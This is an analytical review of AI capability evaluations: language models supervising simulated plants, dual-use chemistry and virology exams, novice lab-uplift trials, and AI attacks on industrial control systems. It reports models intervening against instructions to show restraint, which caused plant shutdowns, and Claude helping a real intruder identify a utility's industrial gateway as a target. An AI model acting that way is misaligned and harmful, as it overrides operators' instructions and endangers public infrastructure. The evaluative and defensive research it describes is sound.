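| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models completed almost every run, but full conventional control and a script of nine simple rules completed all of them, so completion alone is weak evidence of skill. The models were much better than the script at identifying what had gone wrong, although they often changed their diagnoses. Sonnet 5 at high effort reached a correct diagnosis and kept to it in only 22 of its 39 runs. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though they had instructions to show restraint and an exact forecast of the next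 six hours. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 drained the stripper and shut down a plant that would have recovered by itself.

The models caused three shutdowns, all through actions that had passed an automatic safety check. The check evaluated each action separately and covered only the next six hours, but the liquid in the stripper took longer than that to drift out of range.

The comparison favored conventional control in some ways and the language models in others. Engineers had tuned the conventional system specifically for the Tennessee Eastman plant, and a newly built plant would have nothing so refined. The language models could use a simulation that started from the plant's exact state and included the current disturbance. No real plant offers that, and Alhazmi treats it as an upper limit on how much prediction could help. The models may also have been trained on some of the many papers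 about controlling this plant.

Elicitation also affected the results. The summary first given to the models listed the target and actual product mixes but not the gap between them. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 took no action and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the gap to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. An evaluator who had tried only the first version would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

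### What a good score on a simulated column shows

Distillation columns have a standard simulation, in which 40 stages separate two substances. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for the top and bottom products every five minutes. A conventional controller, which plans its moves using a simplified mathematical model of the column, adjusted the flows to meet them. The baseline was the same type of controller working alone.

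Rosenthal measured the accumulated error, ∫|y − r| dt, where y is the actual purity and r is the required purity. The language model's error was probably no more than 36% of the conventional controller's when the task was to reach a new target away from the column's usual operating conditions, but about ten times the controller's when the task was to hold a target despite a disturbance. A second model family also did badly with disturbances, but its results did not clearly confirm the advantage with new targets.

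On its own, the good result is evidence that the language model can read purities and flows, choose sensible targets, and improve on a respected method where that method's simplified model fits poorly. The language model did this part of an operator's job well. But the result does not show that it can keep the column steady, as the second task makes clear. Both tasks also took place in an unusually clean column. The simulation represents the column's condition with 82 numbers, which give the composition and the amount of liquid at each of 41 places.

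None of those numbers represents fouling, the deposits that build up on the trays and heat-transfer surfaces of a real column. Fouling slows heat transfer, and settings that once worked stop working. Before accepting a target, the safety gate in Rosenthal's study copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead, and blocks the target if the copy breaks any of nine limits. The copy is exact because the column is itself a simulation. At a real plant, the copy would continue to represent a clean column until someone noticed the fouling and updated it. The Tennessee Eastman model does include random changes in heat transfer, but none of Alhazmi's 13 scenarios used them.

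Alhazmi's scenarios also had no faulty sensors. The readings were noisy, but noise tends to average out, while a sensor that has drifted gives steady, plausible readings that are wrong. Shou and colleagues describe a water-tank study in which a language model improved a controller's normal performance but made erratic adjustments when a measurement kept drifting. Experienced operators may know which instruments to distrust, but testing an AI system only with working sensors can't establish whether it could learn this too. Readings can also be misleading because someone has attacked the plant's controllers, a danger researchers study in laboratory plants.

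A poor score on the simulated column also needs careful interpretation. In one set of ten runs, Rosenthal's language model abandoned the required purity six times, and adding one line to its instructions stopped this completely. The simulation is easier than a real column in most respects, but it lacks help that a real plant would provide, such as maintenance records and colleagues on the previous shift.

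Local practice may be the hardest thing to simulate. Downs and Skogestad describe an Eastman process for making esters in which too high a production rate caused alcohol to build up in a recycle loop. The build-up took 12 to 24 hours to develop fully, and a rate that was safe one day could cause it the next. Because a mistake meant hours of lost production, operators ran the plant below its best rate. Engineers eventually changed which flow the operators controlled, so that if someone asked for too much, the plant drew in less feed and stayed stable. The operators then stopped fearing they would go too far and learned to find the best rate themselves. An AI supervisor trained on their earlier decisions would have learned to keep the rate low without learning why, and training it on a simulation that left out the build-up would have given it no reason to do so.

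## Chemistry and biology: written exams against laboratory trials

A simulated plant is a suitable test for an AI system that acts through software, but in a chemistry or biology laboratory a person does the physical work and a language model mostly contributes advice. Evaluators estimate how useful that advice is mainly through written exams on laboratory practice and trials in which novices do laboratory work with or without a model. In 2025 a leading model outscored nearly all the experts who took one of these exams. But a large laboratory trial with models of the same generation found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished the work.

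### A chemistry exam with 600 questions

Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, announced an exam called DualChem in October 2026. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, advised on the exam. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. They are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm.

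Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%, with the best reaching about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help.

An improvement of half is large for people who had already spent years studying the subject. But Sehwag's announcement, which summarises a longer paper, leaves out how many people took part and how Scale divided them into groups. Without the number of participants, a reader can't work out how much of the gain might be due to chance. The announcement also gives no score for experienced chemists, so a reader can't tell whether 67% is expert-level or only better than a new graduate would score.

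With a model's help, the graduates did about as well as the average model did alone. They may have added little of their own and passed on the model's answers, including its mistakes.

DualChem also covers refusals. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and Sehwag reports only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing. If Scale marked refusals as wrong, the scores somewhat understate the models' knowledge.

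DualChem's topics all belong to laboratory chemistry, and manufacture at scale is a different skill. A full-size reactor has far less surface for its volume than a flask, so it loses heat less easily. A company that moves a reaction from the bench to a plant has to work out cooling, control and recycling, and usually keeps the results to itself. A model could do very well on DualChem and know almost none of this. A poor score would be equally weak evidence about manufacture, since a model might be good at controlling a reactor without knowing how to purify a sample.

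### A virology exam about experiments that go wrong

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by one of its researchers, describes the format. The model reads about a problem in a virology laboratory and the necessary background, then has to work out which factors matter and which to change.

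Troubleshooting is a sensible place to look for knowledge that is rarely published, because journals mostly print the version of an experiment that worked, and what researchers learn from failures tends to stay in the laboratory. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent AI model, virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Images can convey what Collins calls ostensive knowledge, which practitioners share by pointing at something they can't describe in words.

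Every question also needs an answer that a program can mark. The exam can therefore test knowledge that virologists had never written down but could put into words when asked, though not manual skills such as keeping a steady hand.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing on a question with n statements succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, which is 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. A score of 25%, which guessing would earn on an ordinary four-option exam, is therefore respectable here.

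Strict marking also magnifies differences between candidates. If a candidate judges each statement correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all six statements in a question right is p<sup>6</sup>. This is 26% when p is 0.8 and 53% when p is 0.9. So a candidate who scores twice as high as another may be only modestly better at judging individual statements.

The experts who provided the human baseline had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each, could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21.1% for the questions without images, the only ones its developers used.

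Zhang and colleagues write that the leading model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, identifies the model as OpenAI's o3. The 94% is the share of experts it beat, not its exam score, and a model can beat nearly all the experts while getting much of the exam wrong. The experts were also barred from asking colleagues, which a virologist would normally do after a failed experiment. Their scores are therefore a fair measure of one expert working alone but probably understate what a laboratory could do.

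Developers still report VCT scores in late 2026, although biology benchmarks have aged. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined such tests for RAND with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

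where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Once θ is far above b for every new model, they all get the question right and it no longer distinguishes them. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks had become uninformative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. Checking that theory requires evidence from outside the benchmarks.

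### Novices at a screen

A model's own score doesn't show what a person could do with the model. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave exam questions and longer computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from early and mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

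On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the expert average. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar exam about organisms that infect people, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Novices' average accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect as novices being 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the chance itself.

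The written exams also had very few participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered all of them, alternating between questions with and without a model. Another 47, who could program, took the computing tasks, usually one each. The results can show that models helped those ten people, but they are weak evidence of how much a typical novice would gain, particularly because some participants had already worked on evaluating or prompting language models.

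In one task, a long virology design exercise, the group with models scored 53% and the group without them scored 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the task. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because much of a model's help to a novice is in finding the right source. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group is given to read.

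The assisted novices often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to do better. Deferring is reasonable in an exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark, but in a laboratory it could waste a week of work.

### Novices at a bench

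*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were short or were pilots with ten people or fewer.

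The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology. Both groups then had 39 four-hour sessions.

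Together, the five tasks represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept cells alive, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

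Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering participants or more than doubling their success rate.

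Results for single tasks were more favourable to the models, though mostly inconclusive. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. They made several such comparisons without adjusting for the number, so this result deserves less weight than the main one. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

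Few people finished, so Hong and colleagues looked for a way to use the partial results. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model that used evidence from each of the five tasks to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of participants with AI than without it reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

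The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but Hong and colleagues chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. The 22 steps are also not independent evidence, since someone who never starts a task misses every step in it.

### Why the exams and the bench disagreed

One explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write exam questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details matter and can't easily recognise a bad answer. The participants' reports fit this account. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like,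 which is hard to convey in text.

Poor elicitation may also have contributed. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the most informative thing to send. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, nor did those who uploaded more images. More practice with chatbots might therefore have helped less than expected, though struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

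Neither explanation concerns the quality of the advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them. The researchers conclude that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

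The original results support them. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced wrong sequences and wrong materials for the DNA task. People with models ordered materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to order the right ones.

The pattern across tasks is evidence against attributing the whole gap to tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which newcomers traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it. Assembling DNA was one of the two tasks that most participants failed, even though it involves a lot of work with sequences on a screen, which a language model should be good at. This gives some support to the view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard.

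Models that beat experts on exams still gave a lot of bad advice, partly because their scores were low in absolute terms. On the molecular biology test, the best model in the study by Zhang and colleagues beat the experts by 49% to 33% but still got about half the questions wrong. An expert who gets a wrong suggestion may spot it or try something else, while a novice may spend days on it. A single bad choice early in a laboratory procedure can also spoil everything after it, whereas a wrong answer on an exam doesn't affect the next question. High marks relative to experts were therefore a poor guide to how far a novice would get.

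There is also good reason to distrust the trial. Its size depended on a forecast that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the organisers expected 12% and 27%, or about nine and 21 successes. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, too few for the trial to detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

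The models are also old, and developers have since released several generations of stronger systems. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, among others. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, and a newer model corrected both errors in their example.

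Better advice removes one obstacle, but the transcripts don't show how many novices would have succeeded with it, since a participant who orders the right materials still has to use them. For mid-2025 models, the trial is reasonable evidence that exam scores overstated the help a novice could get in eight weeks. It is weak evidence that models of late 2026 would help as little, and it doesn't show that current systems are harmless in a novice's hands, because it tested different systems.

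### What counts as uplift

These results are hard to compare partly because researchers use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. In AI safety, the word refers to an increase in human capability, with attention to whether the increase creates risk. In research on human performance, it means any measurable gain in output, whatever the purpose. The word also implies improvement, which the evidence may not support. That expectation can affect the statistical analysis, as in the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test that could detect only a benefit from AI.

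Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple definition for harmful uses. Their uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

where HAI is how well people perform with an AI system and H is how well they perform with ordinary resources. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people can't do the task at all by themselves, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has given someone an entirely new capability. The same calculation works for the harmless or ambiguous tasks in the studies above.

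| Test | Participants | Without AI | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Novices | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| DualChem | Chemistry graduates | about 32% | about 48% | about 1.5 |
| Active Site trial, cell culture | Novices | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Active Site trial, three central tasks | Novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

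The ratio works on any scale, but it depends heavily on the starting point. In cell culture, U would have been only 1.8 even if every participant with a model had succeeded. The ratio is also unstable when only a few people succeed. If two more people had completed the central tasks with AI, it would have risen from 0.8 to 1.2.

The starting point depends in turn on who takes part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. For chemistry, they must have passed at least one college-level course but not finished a degree in the subject. The chemistry graduates in the DualChem study would be too expert under that rule. None of these studies gave models to working scientists. Hong and colleagues point to other work in which AI systems have collaborated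 successfully with trained researchers, who can reject bad suggestions.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Testing the AI system alone shows whether people contributed anything or merely relayed its output. Zhang and colleagues tested all three for most tasks, and so found that novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. The Active Site trial had no AI-only condition, only the other two. A chatbot can't grow cells by itself, but the organisers could have had experts mark its advice separately. The later analysis of the transcripts partly filled that gap.

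Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked three groups of non-experts to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. Another group never had a model, and the last had one from the start. Specialists graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likely success without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues use "generative uplift" to mean help with a new plan, measured as the difference between first-day plans made with and without a model. Revisionist uplift is how much plans improved on the second day.

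The first-day comparison is sound in principle. The second lacks a control group that revised its plans without the model, so it can't separate the model's contribution from any improvement that comes just from returning to a plan the next day.

In this test of a model before its release, some assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. Uplift met the criteria only in the radiological domain. An earlier RAND study, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without models from 2023 and found no significant difference between the two groups. Both studies resemble an expert-marked essay exam more than a laboratory trial. Nobody could ethically carry out the plans, so the accuracy of the grades depends on how well specialists can judge what would work.

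Readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference", which is dangerous in safety work. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is worse here than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that matters, such as U = 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to claim safety should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects outside limits set in advance.

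By that standard, the Active Site trial is more informative than its headline result suggests. The upper limit on uplift for the central tasks was 2.62, which is evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models but doesn't rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues offer fivefold only as an example. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people might try and how much harm a single success would do.

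Trials are also slow. Active Site's ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, when developers had already moved on. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, with an equation of the form

U ≈ β<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>

where each B is a score on a public benchmark and each β is the weight that past trials suggest it deserves. Evaluators would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a danger line. The difficulty is in finding the weights. Researchers would need trials of many models on the same tasks, and for hands-on virology work they have one large trial, in which participants switched freely among several models.

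## Industrial control security: tests in laboratory plants

The novices in the Active Site trial had to carry out a model's advice themselves. At a waterworks or a chemical plant, computers open the valves and start the pumps, so an AI system that gains control of those computers can act on the equipment directly. Engineers call such computers and controllers operational technology (OT), as distinct from information technology (IT), the office machines that handle email and invoices.

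An attacker who wants to do serious damage to a plant usually needs both the computer security skills to reach a controller and send it commands, and the engineering knowledge to tell what the physical process will not survive. Much of what people know about breaking into networks is public, so an evaluator can build a test of network access from open sources. Knowledge of what would wreck a particular plant is mostly confined to the people who run it, and a test of that knowledge runs into all the obstacles that secrecy creates.

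### The scarcer skill

Recent attacks suggest that most intruders lack the engineering knowledge. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by a security company's industrial team, calls many modern attempts to tamper with industrial automation "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Its main exception is an attack on an Israeli food producer, whose intruders showed considerable understanding of refrigeration. They destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

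Malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants deleted itself before it did anything, because of a mistake in its code. Its developers had also left the part meant to interfere with the equipment unfinished. Only the component that spread it between computers worked. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has long been easy, but that attackers have rarely spent the years in an industry that it takes to learn which command would be ruinous.

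A companion review, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), counts 163 incidents that victims confirmed during the quarter and describes five under the heading of attacks on control systems. Ransomware at a water plant in North Dakota forced staff to work manually for about 16 hours, but the water stayed safe. Built-in protection stopped an attack on a Swedish power station. A student in Taiwan delayed four trains by 48 minutes. Intruders falsified fuel readings at American petrol stations, and other intruders changed equipment settings at waterworks in five Polish towns. None of the five descriptions includes wrecked machinery, although the review also cites an earlier incident in Køge, Denmark, that burst a water main.

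A shortage of engineering knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could attackers' motives. A ransomware gang wants payment and doesn't need to understand water treatment, and a government may prefer to wait. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* summarises an annual review by the industrial security company Dragos, which found that during 2025 attackers were actively mapping how infrastructure controls its physical processes. SANS, a security training organisation, concludes from the same review that "the absence of immediate disruption is no longer a sign of safety". If that is right, some intruders who seem to lack engineering knowledge may have it and be waiting.

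A few attackers have also had this knowledge for a long time. Kaspersky's researchers discuss a piece of malware from 2005 that quietly falsified engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions, and whoever wrote it must have known the physics well. The researchers expect AI tools to soon close the gap between today's ordinary attackers and those earlier experts. They reason that industrial companies increasingly put OT problems to public models, which accumulate knowledge of the field as a result. That assumes developers train their models on what those companies type. Models might also learn enough from textbooks and equipment manuals, in which case it would make little difference whether companies kept their problems private.

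### Claude and the model waterworks

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a scale model of a water treatment plant. PNNL built the model plant and operates it for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect infrastructure. This was one of the first published tests of a language model on a physical copy of an industrial system.

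Their purpose was defensive. After a real attack, other organisations often receive only a written account, and they have to rebuild the attack to check whether new protections would stop it. PNNL's system rebuilds an attack from a description in plain English and runs it against an isolated copy of the target. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that defending the model plant against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, and that rebuilding such an attack would typically have taken weeks.

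Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* attributes the three-hour figure to a PNNL estimate and applies it only to the rebuilding. Neither organisation's announcement reports a human team trying the same task, so the "weeks" come from general experience. Neither announcement reports how many runs failed. The gain is so large that a careful baseline would probably not erase it, but the figures are too rough to support a precise ratio.

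To succeed in this test, Claude had to turn a known attack into working software. Whoever devised the attack had already decided what to do to the plant, and the description given to Claude included that decision. The researchers had also written software tools for it to use. When one of these failed during a run, Claude noticed and substituted another known method that did the same job. The test is good evidence of Claude's skill with computers, but almost no evidence of whether it knew what would put a waterworks out of action, because nobody asked it to work that out.

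The testbed would have let evaluators ask a harder question, at least in part. PNNL describes working pumps, valves, tanks and sensors that can reproduce an overflowing tank, badly treated water, or operators losing track of what the plant is doing. But the model uses air instead of ozone in the treatment tanks, and small lights instead of the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. So although a tank can really overflow, someone has to judge separately whether the water would have made people ill.

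PNNL paid for the research from its own investment programme and was not promoting a commercial security product. Anthropic, which sells the model, presented the result as an argument for partnerships like its work with the US government on nuclear risk. It wrote that neither side could have run the experiment alone, since PNNL had the expertise and the plant. This fairly describes the difficulty outside evaluators face. Few developers own a waterworks where they could test a model, though they can test it on open-source code in their own offices.

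### Attack plans on paper

In October 2026, the cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. It gave the models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach specific objectives. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan.

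Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in about 90% of their attempts, while three other frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best non-American one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250. Luck is then very unlikely to explain a gap between 32% and 90%, even if some attempts shared a target. But the low scores could reflect refusals or weak elicitation as well as a lack of knowledge. Frenos withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same models or compare the results with what the developers have published.

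Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told reporters that the setup was relatively simple and that a better harness could have improved the results. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, feedback and a record of what it has tried. The low scores are therefore closer to a minimum for the models' abilities than to their limit.

Producing a plan is also weaker evidence of capability than carrying out an attack. A model in this test only had to produce a complete plan, so it didn't have to cope with a network that differed from its description or a pump that failed to respond. It also didn't have to decide what was worth attacking, since Frenos specified the objectives. Connecting an objective to a series of steps may still have required some engineering, so the test probably measured a little process knowledge and a lot of general planning, which the published scores don't separate.

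Frenos sells security to the kind of organisation these results would worry. That is a reason to want the details the company withheld, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### A perfect score in a private laboratory

In the same month, Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, published results from tests of AI models in its own OT laboratory, which it had isolated from other networks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the edge of a network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

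Reports differ on what the AI did in 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies the figure to both breaching the network and manipulating the equipment, while Townsend applies it only to reaching the network.

Moving the equipment is a further achievement because the models had to understand an unfamiliar system well enough to make it respond. Neither PNNL's rebuilt attack nor a paper plan required this in quite the same way. But a model that can open a valve may not know which valve would ruin the plant. A scenario tests that knowledge only if the model has to find the harmful action by itself, and "every objective met" doesn't establish that it did, because the objectives may already have named the equipment to move.

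A perfect score also can't show the models' limits. If each scenario were an independent trial, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%, at the 95% confidence level. Scenarios in one laboratory probably resemble one another, which makes them weaker evidence about plants elsewhere.

Booz Allen has a substantial commercial interest in this area. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises three OT laboratories and more than 500 completed OT security assessments. In a press release a month before the plant results, Booz Allen (2026) announced both a test of 18 models on an ordinary computer network and a new product for defending against autonomous AI attackers.

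In the September test, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion at first. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. The target was an office network, so the finding may not carry over fully to industrial equipment. If it does, the differences that Frenos found between models could shrink quickly once someone wrote better software around the weaker ones, and an operator reassured by a 5% success rate would be assuming that no attacker would write that software.

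### A government test that stopped at the office

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells no security products, separate network access from control of a plant more clearly than the commercial tests do, partly by accident. AISI built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for attack exercises. One represents a company's office network and takes 32 steps to take over, while the other represents an industrial control system and takes seven.

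Early results on the industrial range were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the most recent of them averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, later took over the office network in three of ten attempts but failed on the industrial range. These results seemed to suggest that AI could not yet compromise operational technology (OT).

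AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned against that reading, because the model had got stuck on the IT sections of the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The arithmetic explains why such a failure is uninformative. The chance of finishing is

P(finish) = P(IT) × P(OT | IT)

where P(IT) is the chance of getting through the office part and P(OT | IT) is the chance of then getting through the industrial part. When a model never passes the office part, the test yields a score of zero and no information at all about the last term.

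AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results.

| Model | Office range completed | Industrial range completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | No; stuck on IT steps |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No; stuck on IT steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

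Neither factor can be smaller than the product, so the newer version must have got through the industrial part in at least 30% of the attempts that reached it. The earlier version may have been nearly as capable of this, but nobody could have known. AISI says the improvement came from a later iteration of the same model. Anyone who had concluded from the April result that the model couldn't attack industrial systems would have been out of date within weeks.

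Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59% in the earlier comparison, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. However, the ranges are easier than real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. Completing seven steps on an undefended simulation is good evidence that a model can operate industrial controls it has reached, but weaker evidence that it could reach them at a monitored plant.

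### The intrusion at Monterrey

A real attack included conditions that the laboratory tests had left out. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Investigators recovered a large collection of the intruder's material, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items from it.

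Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an intruder used Claude to survey a utility's office network. The intruder was looking for data to steal and showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Claude recognised one server as a gateway to industrial equipment and judged it an important target, although nobody had briefed it on such systems. The AI models the intruder was using then tried and failed to get through the gateway, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever entered the operational technology network.

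Unlike Frenos's models, Claude was not given a description of an industrial target or told to look for one. It was also working against a real utility, whose defences held. In those respects the case is better evidence than a laboratory test. But it is a single case, and it became known because the intruder's records came to light. The comparison can't include intrusions, successful or not, that left no such records.

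Commentators disagree about what Claude contributed. It recognised the gateway and explained why it mattered, which gave the intruder real help in the form of a target he or she would probably have missed. Help Net Security argues that this was "exactly the ingredient" whose absence had kept such attacks rare. But earlier in the same article, it described that ingredient as knowledge of what would destroy a compressor. Recognising industrial equipment on a network takes much less skill than that kind of process knowledge.

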